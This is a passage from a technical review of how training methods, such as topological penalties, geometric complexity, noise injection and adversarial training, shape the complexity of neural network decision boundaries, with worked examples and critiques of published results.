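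Chen and colleagues say that their topological penalty has a bigger advantage on noisy data. This is true compared with other geometric penalties. With 20% of the labels perturbed, the error was 30.2% for Bai and colleagues' method and 30.6% for the elastica penalty. But the ordinary norm penalty was almost as good as the topological one at every noise level, and it beat both of the other geometric methods on average over the UCI data.

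Such a penalty may be less useful in image networks. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* found signs that the full region for each label is already connected. If so, the boundary's complexity lies mostly in its folds, which this penalty does not penalise.

### Simplifying whole peaks

Nigmetov, Krishnapriyan and colleagues (2020), in *Topological Regularization via Persistence-Sensitive Optimization*, applied a gradient of the same type to a neural network. The gradient acts only at the paired points, which may be only a few of thousands. On a function with four peaks, sampled at 10,000 points, 50 steps of gradient descent did not remove the two lower peaks. In a fully connected network, where changing the output at one input also changes it at others, 30 steps pushed the whole function towards a constant, including the large peaks. They penalised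 the height of each small peak above its saddle instead of its distance from zero, but Chen and colleagues' penalty also rewards shrinking f, so it could fail in the same way.

Their alternative first computes a simplified copy g of the function f, lowering each small peak to the level of the saddle that joins it to a larger one. They then train the network for 5 to 10 steps to reduce ‖f − g‖². Every sampled point on a small peak now contributes to the gradient, and shrinking a large peak increases the penalty. For classification, they apply this to the network's confidence, defined as the gap between its two highest scores. A mislabelled example often creates a small peak of confidence in the wrong label, and flattening that peak makes it easier for the prediction there to switch to the surrounding label.

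They tested this on networks with five hidden layers of 100 units. On seven UCI classification data sets, they report an average relative accuracy gain of 2.9% over networks with no regulariser. The gain over weight decay (an L2 penalty) was smaller, with average accuracy of 87.0% for the topological method and 86.1% for weight decay. Most of that difference comes from the wine data set, where accuracy rose from 60% to 65%. On the smallest data set, the topological method was three percentage points less accurate than the L2 penalty. The topological method also had more chances to do well by luck, because it had four settings to tune, with between 240 and 360 possible combinations per data set, while the L2 penalty had only one setting.

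### Making boundary points differentiable

One can also penalise properties of the boundary by sampling points on it, if one knows how those points move when the weights change. In *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019) derived this movement for any level set of a network, meaning the inputs at which its output F has a given value.

These penalties use Newton's method to move each arbitrary starting point towards the boundary, usually for 10 to 20 iterations. The iterative margin estimate uses the same search. In a deep network, the search usually reaches the boundary, but it can end far from its starting point.

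When the weights θ change slightly, the point must move so that F stays at zero. Many movements satisfy this condition, since a point can also slide along the boundary, and Atzmon and colleagues choose the shortest one, which is perpendicular to the boundary. This gives the point's position as a function of the weights,

p(θ) = p − F(p; θ) ∇F(p) / ‖∇F(p)‖²,

where the p and ∇F(p) on the right keep their current values. Take F(x) = wx − 1, whose boundary point is x = 1/w. At w = 2 the point is 0.5, and the formula becomes p(w) = 0.5 − (0.5w − 1)/2. Its slope is −0.25, which matches the true slope, −1/w². The formula is equivalent to adding one fixed linear layer to the network, so ordinary training software can differentiate any loss that depends on the sampled points.

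Atzmon and colleagues used this to control the margin rather than complexity. One of their losses extends the support vector machine's wide margin to deep networks. They trained networks on small fractions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the labels merged into two classes, and this loss gave higher test accuracy than two standard losses. All the networks used weight decay, so weight decay alone doesn't explain the gain.

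Another loss pushes the boundary at least a chosen distance from each training image. The largest network tested was ResNet-18, with 11.2 million weights. On CIFAR-10, it kept 79.7% accuracy under one version of the PGD attack but only 43.2% under another. The paper attributes this gap to very large gradients at the boundary. An established method of adversarial training reached 51.4% under the second attack.

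They leave a penalty on curvature to future work, and Piwek and colleagues suggest their method as a starting point for penalising complexity. Such a penalty would face two difficulties. Atzmon and colleagues found it hard to spread sampled points evenly over the boundary, especially in high dimensions, so a penalty could miss many of the folds. ReLU boundaries bend only at their creases, so the usual curvature formula gives zero at almost every sampled point.

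### Penalising a strip around the boundary

Training can penalise the boundary's area without computing it. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) shows that adversarial training amounts to minimising the ordinary error plus a penalty on a kind of perimeter. An attacker who can move inputs by up to ε can cause an error on every correctly classified input within ε of the boundary. The extra error is therefore the share of data in a thin strip around the boundary, like the tube whose volume Burfitt and colleagues measure.

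Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a classifier is right everywhere and has k well-separated boundary points. The strip then contains a fraction 2εk of the data. With ε = 0.01, that is 8% for four boundary points and 20% for ten. The penalty is therefore proportional to k, and it varies smoothly with ε and the data density. It still gives no gradient for reducing k here, because moving the boundary points slightly leaves 2εk unchanged. With two or more input variables, however, straightening a fold in the boundary gradually reduces its perimeter.

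*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) proves that, as ε shrinks, this perimeter tends to an ordinary perimeter weighted by the data density. If the best boundary is smooth enough, adversarial training then selects the classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter among the most accurate ones. The theorem applies to exact minimisation over all possible classifiers, which network training does not guarantee.

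*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) similarly avoids counting linear regions. Its penalty uses distances, which change smoothly, to push both the region borders and the decision boundary away from each training point. In small networks, the regions around the data became visibly larger. As with local complexity, though, having fewer region borders near the data does not imply a simpler decision boundary.

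### Networks with curved activations

A network whose units apply a smooth curve, such as the sigmoid or tanh, has no flat pieces to count. Xia Hu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Model Complexity of Neural Networks with Curve Activation Functions*, approximate each unit's curve with tangent lines. They start with one line per unit and add more where these reduce the error most, until the network's outputs are off by no more than 0.1 on average. A unit that operates only on the nearly straight part of its curve needs few lines. With d inputs, mᵢ units in layer i, and kᵢⱼ lines for unit j of that layer, the complexity is

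C = d × Σ over layers of log(kᵢ₁ + kᵢ₂ + … − mᵢ + 1).

The measure is the logarithm of an upper limit on the number of linear regions in the approximation. Suppose a layer has two inputs and three units that need one, two and three lines. The units contribute 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 places where the formula changes, so the limit is (3 + 1)² = 16 regions, although three lines divide a plane into at most seven. The measure describes the whole function instead of the boundary. It also fails the invariance test, because doubling the outputs doubles the approximation error and can require more lines.

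The table gives the results for a tanh network with three hidden layers, trained on two interleaved half-moons. The L1 penalty acts on the absolute values of the weights.

| Training | Complexity C | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.17 | 45,772 |
| L2 penalty | 26.55 | 545 |
| L1 penalty | 25.78 | 382 |
| Customised L1 penalty | 25.11 | 356 |
| Pruning | 25.02 | 182 |

On CIFAR-10, the L1 and L2 penalties also slowed the growth of complexity and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. Ordinary weight penalties can therefore reduce this measure considerably without targeting it.

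The last two rows are methods that Xia Hu and colleagues derived from the measure. Pruning removes the units that operate most on the curved part of their range, so it needs no gradient of the complexity. The customised L1 penalty scales the penalty on each unit's incoming weights by the average slope of the unit's curve. This penalises units that behave almost linearly more heavily and leaves the others freer to behave nonlinearly. On CIFAR-10, it behaved much like ordinary L1 when the penalty was weak. When the penalty was strong, ordinary L1 lowered test accuracy by about three points, while the customised version did not. This makes the customised penalty easier to tune, but does not show that it improves on an ordinary L1 penalty of well-chosen strength.

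### Cost and scale

The methods differ in what they penalise, so their gains are not directly comparable, but the table shows how far each test went.

| Method | Largest test | Main extra cost | Compared with a weight or norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 60,000 digits; 4,096 features on a smaller set | Second derivatives at each training point | Lower error on 6 of 8 small data sets |
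| Chen and colleagues | 1,092 examples; 166 inputs on a smaller set | Values at all graph points, at every step | 1.3 points better on UCI data |
| Nigmetov and colleagues | Over 40,000 examples | A neighbour graph and occasional simplification | 0.9 points better on UCI data |
| Atzmon and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 to 20 Newton iterations per step | Better on small training sets, for a margin loss |
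| Xia Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | Output distribution of every unit | Similar to weak L1, better than strong L1 |

There seems to be no published large-scale test of a penalty on boundary complexity. The study with the largest network in the table tested margin control, and the studies with the largest data sets used small models. *Persistence-based topological optimization*, a March 2026 survey by Carrière, Ike and colleagues, still uses the penalty of Chen and colleagues as its reference for penalising a model's topological complexity. *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021) tested a topological regulariser on CIFAR-10 with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, but the regulariser acts on the path of the weights during training, not on the decision boundary.

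The amount of computation is one likely reason. Chen and colleagues' method needs the classifier's output at every point of the graph each time the weights change. On ImageNet, with its 1.3 million training images, each step would process the whole training set, about 5,000 times as many images as an ordinary step with a batch of 256. The method would also have to repeat the pairing for each of the 1,000 classes. Evaluating the penalty on a small sample of images would take less computation, but the resulting graph could miss the small islands that the penalty is meant to remove.

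## Training methods that change the boundary indirectly

Common training methods may also simplify the boundary, even though nobody designed them to. Much of the research on this question measures geometric complexity, the average squared slope of a network's output at the training points. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, define it as

geometric complexity = average over training points x of ‖∇ₓf(x)‖²,

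where f(x) is the output score before any conversion to a probability. With several classes, one adds up the squared slopes of all the scores. In a ReLU network, the slope is constant within each linear region, so a region counts in proportion to the number of training points in it, and empty regions do not count at all. The measure is closely related to the graph volume that Bai and colleagues penalised, because √(1 + f′²) is about 1 + f′²/2 when the slope is small.

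### How ordinary training lowers the slope

For a linear function f(x) = Ax + b, the geometric complexity is the sum of the squared entries of A, so weight decay on A penalises exactly this quantity. In a deep ReLU network, the slope at a point is a product of weight matrices with the inactive units removed. Smaller weights usually make this product smaller, but not always.

Large learning rates act less directly. Gradient descent moves in steps of finite size h, so it does not follow the smooth downhill path of the loss L. It stays closer to the smooth path of a modified loss,

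L + (h/4) ‖∇L‖²,

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. Take L = ½w² and h = 0.1. One step multiplies w by 0.9, while smooth descent over the same time multiplies it by 0.9048 on the original loss and by 0.9003 on the modified one. The extra term favours weights at which the loss is less steep. A flatness penalty adds the same kind of term deliberately.

For a batch of B examples, the extra term includes each example's squared weight gradient, multiplied by its squared prediction error and by a factor proportional to h/B. Larger steps and smaller batches therefore penalise large weight gradients more strongly. This penalty also acts on the input slope, because a small change in a layer's input has the same effect as a suitable change in its weights. If a unit computes wx with w = 3 and x = 2, raising x by 0.02 or w by 0.03 gives 6.06 either way. Dherin and colleagues prove an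 inequality linking the input slope to the weight gradients for fully connected layers, but the conversion factor depends on the weights and can change during training. The penalty also weakens as the network fits the data, because the prediction errors approach zero.

To test the predictions, Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2 and batch sizes from 8 to 1,024. All the networks reached zero training loss. Larger learning rates and smaller batches gave lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy. Stronger weight decay, flatness penalties and penalties on each layer's largest stretching factor also lowered geometric complexity. The results were similar with momentum, but the effect of batch size was unclear with Adam.

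Geometric complexity also fell as the share of mislabelled training images rose to 25%. This is surprising, since fitting a wrong label should require extra changes in the output. It may be because each network was measured when its test accuracy peaked, probably before it had fitted the wrong labels. Noisy labels also increase the loss for confident predictions, which favours smaller scores and therefore smaller slopes. The experiment does not show that label noise simplifies a fully trained network.

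Another method adds geometric complexity directly to the loss. When Dherin and colleagues tried this, test accuracy rose on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they ran the CIFAR-10 experiment only once per setting, and the penalty took so much computation that they stopped training before accuracy peaked. More recent work has extended the idea beyond classification. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) penalises the squared slopes of two functions, one for the predicted mean and one for its precision. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) applies a local version of the penalty to a different type of model, low-rank tensor products. According to that paper, researchers average over the training points because the exact average over the whole input space is intractable for a deep network with many inputs.

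### The same slope with a different boundary

Multiplying f by ten multiplies its geometric complexity by 100 but doesn't move the boundary, so the measure fails the invariance test. The boundary can also change while geometric complexity stays the same. For example, the earlier one-input network has a slope of 1 or −1 at every positive x except at its kinks, so its geometric complexity is 1 if all the training points are at positive x and none are at kinks. Subtracting 2 from its output leaves the geometric complexity at 1 but reduces the number of boundary points from three to one.

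Dividing the slope by the lead of the correct class removes the effect of scaling. But the inverse of this ratio is a quick estimate of the margin, so the ratio is closer to an inverse margin than to a count of folds in the boundary.

### The generalisation bounds

Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023), in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, use geometric complexity to bound the error on unseen data. They assume a Poincaré inequality, which means that for every function u,

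variance of u over the data ≤ ρ × average of ‖∇u‖²,

with the same constant ρ. A function that varies over the data must then have some slope where the data lie. The assumption fails if the data form separate clusters, because a function can take a different constant value on each. Munn and colleagues consider it reasonable for images, since one can morph one image smoothly into another. It conflicts, however, with the view of Piwek and colleagues that different image classes occupy separate regions.

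For two classes and n training examples, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on unseen data ≤ M + 12√π C/(γn) + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2n),

where C = a₂ + √(a₁ρ/δ). M is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong or classifies correctly by a lead of at most γ. The constants a₁ and a₂ are limits, fixed in advance, on the geometric complexity over the whole data distribution and on the size of the average output.

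The theorem cannot be correct as stated. Suppose 10,000 training inputs are spread evenly through a three-dimensional unit cube, and each label is a coin toss. The function f is zero except for a smooth bump around each training point, with height 1 or −1 to match the sign of the label. If each bump has a radius of one ten-millionth, its slopes are enormous, but the bumps fill so little of the cube that the geometric complexity is far below 0.05. With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.05, a₁ = 0.05 and a₂ = 0.01, the formula limits the error to about 4%, but no classifier can predict coin tosses with an error below 50%. The proof counts the short intervals needed to cover the values of a single function, when it should count the different lists of n values that can be produced across all the allowed functions.

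The same paper's experiments do not depend on the theorem. As a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, its geometric complexity and generalisation gap rose together, with both true and random labels. Dividing the complexity by the margin removed its growth, which suggests that much of the growth came from larger output scores.

Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, give another bound, for a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average features. It multiplies the geometric complexity of the features by the sum of 1/d² over pairs of classes, where d is the distance between the two class averages. Scaling all the features leaves this product unchanged. The paper plots the bound for a VGG-13 network on CIFAR-10 and describes it as non-vacuous. But the plot omits a term containing the network's greatest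 possible slope, and it sets the Poincaré constant to about 1,000, a lower limit estimated from the same experiments. The plotted values are therefore not a guarantee, which would need an upper limit on that constant.

They also found that larger learning rates, smaller batches and stronger weight decay lowered the geometric complexity of the features in the first stage of training. The resulting features gave higher accuracy on new classes with only five labelled examples each. This is evidence about the learned features, but it does not show that the decision boundary has fewer folds.

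### What noise, attacks and curvature penalties minimise

Three other methods change the boundary by controlling the loss at or around each training point. Noise injection minimises the average loss on randomly shifted inputs:

average over examples and random ε of ℓ(f(x + ε), y).

Suppose the noise has variance σ² in each input and does not carry x across a border between linear regions. With half the squared error as the loss, the noise then adds exactly (σ²/2)‖∇f(x)‖² to the average loss, so it penalises geometric complexity. With the usual two-class loss, the added amount is approximately

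(σ²/2) × s(1 − s) × ‖∇f(x)‖²,

where s is the predicted probability of the positive class. As in the formula for the Hessian, the factor s(1 − s) gives most weight to training points that the network is unsure about.

Adversarial training replaces the average over shifts with the worst shift, as Lei and colleagues write it:

average over examples of the maximum of ℓ(f(x′), y) over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

For a linear classifier, if a training point x is a distance d from the boundary, the worst shift of size r reduces the correct class's lead f from ‖∇f‖ × d to ‖∇f‖ × (d − r). The loss can therefore become small only if the boundary is more than r away from the training points. The objective does not directly limit the number of folds further out. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that ordinary training moved the boundary closer to both training and test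 images, even late in training, and that adversarial training greatly reduced this movement.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed penalising curvature in 2018. A penalty of this kind compares the loss's gradient at two nearby inputs:

average over examples of ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ₓℓ(x + hz) − ∇ₓℓ(x)‖².

Here ℓ(x) is the loss at x, z is a direction in which the loss rises quickly, h is a small step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is zero if the loss is linear along the step. Penalising it flattens the loss around the data and tends to flatten the boundary, but a flatter loss does not always mean a flatter boundary. In a two-class ReLU network, a step that crosses no region border leaves ∇f unchanged, so the loss gradient changes only because the predicted probability does. The term then penalises the slope of f rather than any bend in it. Rescaling f also changes the term.

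*Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword* (2021) argues that adversarial training, by flattening the boundary, helps attackers who can see only the predicted labels. These attackers need to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which is easier when the boundary is flat.

### Robust training removes some folds and adds others

The evidence on adversarial training seems contradictory. Piwek and colleagues counted fewer boundary pieces after adversarial training, and Paiton and colleagues found that the boundaries were flatter and further from the images. But Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, report that adversarial training produces more complex boundaries. Their theory gives reasons to expect both simpler and more complex boundaries.

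Robust training can simplify the boundary by leaving wrong labels unfitted. Suppose the data form 100 equally common clusters of radius ρ, each with a single true class, and 1% of the training labels are wrong. With about 76,000 examples, there is a 95% chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled one. A network that fits all the wrong labels has a small region of wrong predictions around each mislabelled example. Every input is then within 2ρ of such a region, so an attacker who can move inputs that far can cause an error on any of them, although the regions may be too small to affect ordinary accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks left some mislabelled images unfitted, which removes the regions around them. The networks also left some unusual but correctly labelled images unfitted, which partly explains their lower test accuracy.

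Robust training can also require extra folds. In a simplified version of an example from Sanyal and colleagues, one class lies at the points (a, a) in the plane and the other at (a, a + 1), for every whole number a. The straight line x₂ = x₁ + ½ separates the classes but is only 0.354 from every point. A staircase with steps of length 1 also separates them and stays 0.5 away. An attack radius of 0.4 therefore rules out every straight boundary but not the staircase. Above 0.5, the neighbourhoods of opposite classes overlap, and no boundary can protect every point.

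The complicated-looking staircase follows a short rule: a point's class depends on whether its two coordinates, each rounded to a whole number, have an even sum. Sanyal and colleagues point out that the class of such rules has a VC dimension no larger than that of straight lines, so a complex boundary in input space need not come from a complex class of functions.

### A radius beyond which robustness needs a bend

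In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022) look for radii at which image data would require such extra folds. For each training image, they take as many nearest neighbours from another class as the image has input values. A flat boundary can normally separate the image from all of them. They then find the weighted average of these neighbours that is closest to the image, and call its distance r′.

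If the network must give the image's label to everything within r′, it must also give that label to this average. A flat boundary cannot have the average on the image's side and all the neighbours on the other, so the boundary has to bend. R* is the smallest r′ in the data set. It is compared with R/2, half the smallest distance between two images of different classes. In the table, "critical averages" are those closer to their image than R/2.

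| Data | R/2 | R* | Critical averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.788 | 0.255 | 2,501 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 | 132 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.906 | 0 |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 | 0 |

Another table in the paper gives R* as 0.525 for house numbers. According to the abstract, R* is below R/2 for common benchmarks, but this holds for only two of the four data sets. When R* is above R/2, the test is inconclusive. On the staircase data, for example, R* is 0.707 and R/2 is 0.5, although straight boundaries already fail at 0.354.

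Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 commonly allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 moves an image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, three times R*.

Kienitz and colleagues then tested 13 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the 132 critical averages, along with versions of the same architectures retrained without robust methods. In the four pairs they report in the main text, the robust networks gave 79–94% of the averages the original image's label, compared with 50–62% for the retrained versions. They conclude that robust networks learn more complex boundaries.

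This evidence is indirect because they did not count folds or measure curvature. The 132 averages are also a tiny share of the 450,000 they computed. A network can also give the average the original label without bending its boundary, if it misclassifies some of the neighbours. Robust networks make more training errors, so this could account for part of the difference.

The claim about label noise has a firmer basis in the images themselves. Most of the critical averages for CIFAR-10 were blurs with no recognisable object, so training with a radius above R* can require a network to give a definite label to such a blur. But just above R* this affects very few images, and adding all 132 averages to the training set had no measurable effect on accuracy.

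To get a stronger effect, Kienitz and colleagues added 26,608 averages that met a looser criterion, based on each image's own distance to its nearest neighbour of another class. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell when they gave the averages the original image's label but rose when they used the neighbours' label. On house numbers, accuracy fell with either label. For CIFAR-10, 0.578 is therefore better understood as the distance at which labels start to become doubtful than as a point where performance suddenly drops.

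### How much of the conflict is real

The staircase shows that the main findings can all be true of the same boundary. Replacing the straight line with the staircase increases each point's distance to the boundary from 0.354 to 0.5. The boundary is closest at the middle of a flat step, where its curvature is zero, as it was on the line. A measurement like Paiton and colleagues' would therefore show a boundary that is farther away and just as flat, while a count of its pieces would rise with every step.

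| Study | What it measured | Result after robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Piwek and colleagues | All pieces, with two inputs | Fewer |
| Paiton and colleagues | Curvature and distance near images | Flatter and further away |
| Kienitz and colleagues | Labels at 132 averages of images | More bends, by inference |
| Lei and colleagues | Disagreement between runs | More |

Most of the conflict probably comes from these differences in measurement. The disagreement that Lei and colleagues found largely follows the error, so it is not evidence that the boundary has more folds. Even Paiton and colleagues' results depend on the measure. Their adversarially trained network had a flatter boundary, but eight of the ten classes had a more even mix of other labels nearby.

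The data and the attack radius also matter. Piwek and colleagues used perturbations of 0.01 on the spirals. CIFAR-10 has far more input dimensions, and networks are often trained on much larger perturbations. It is still unknown whether robust image networks have more folds overall. A more direct test would be to train the same architecture at several attack radii, with everything else fixed, and count the decision regions.

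Adversarial training may not inevitably reduce ordinary accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proves that, under a condition on the margin, a classifier that minimises the adversarial objective also has the lowest possible ordinary error. In its experiments, larger networks had lower ordinary error after adversarial training. Smaller networks may therefore lose some accuracy because they cannot form the boundary that the attack radius requires.

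A simpler boundary can improve or reduce accuracy, depending on how simple the task's true boundary is at the scale of the perturbations. The straight line and the staircase classify inputs differently only in the small triangles between them. If the true boundary is the line, robust training that produces the staircase adds errors on new inputs in those triangles, whereas the line causes errors there if the true boundary is the staircase. The training points are the same in both cases and can't show which boundary is right, so in practice one has to try several perturbation radii and compare accuracy on held-out examples.
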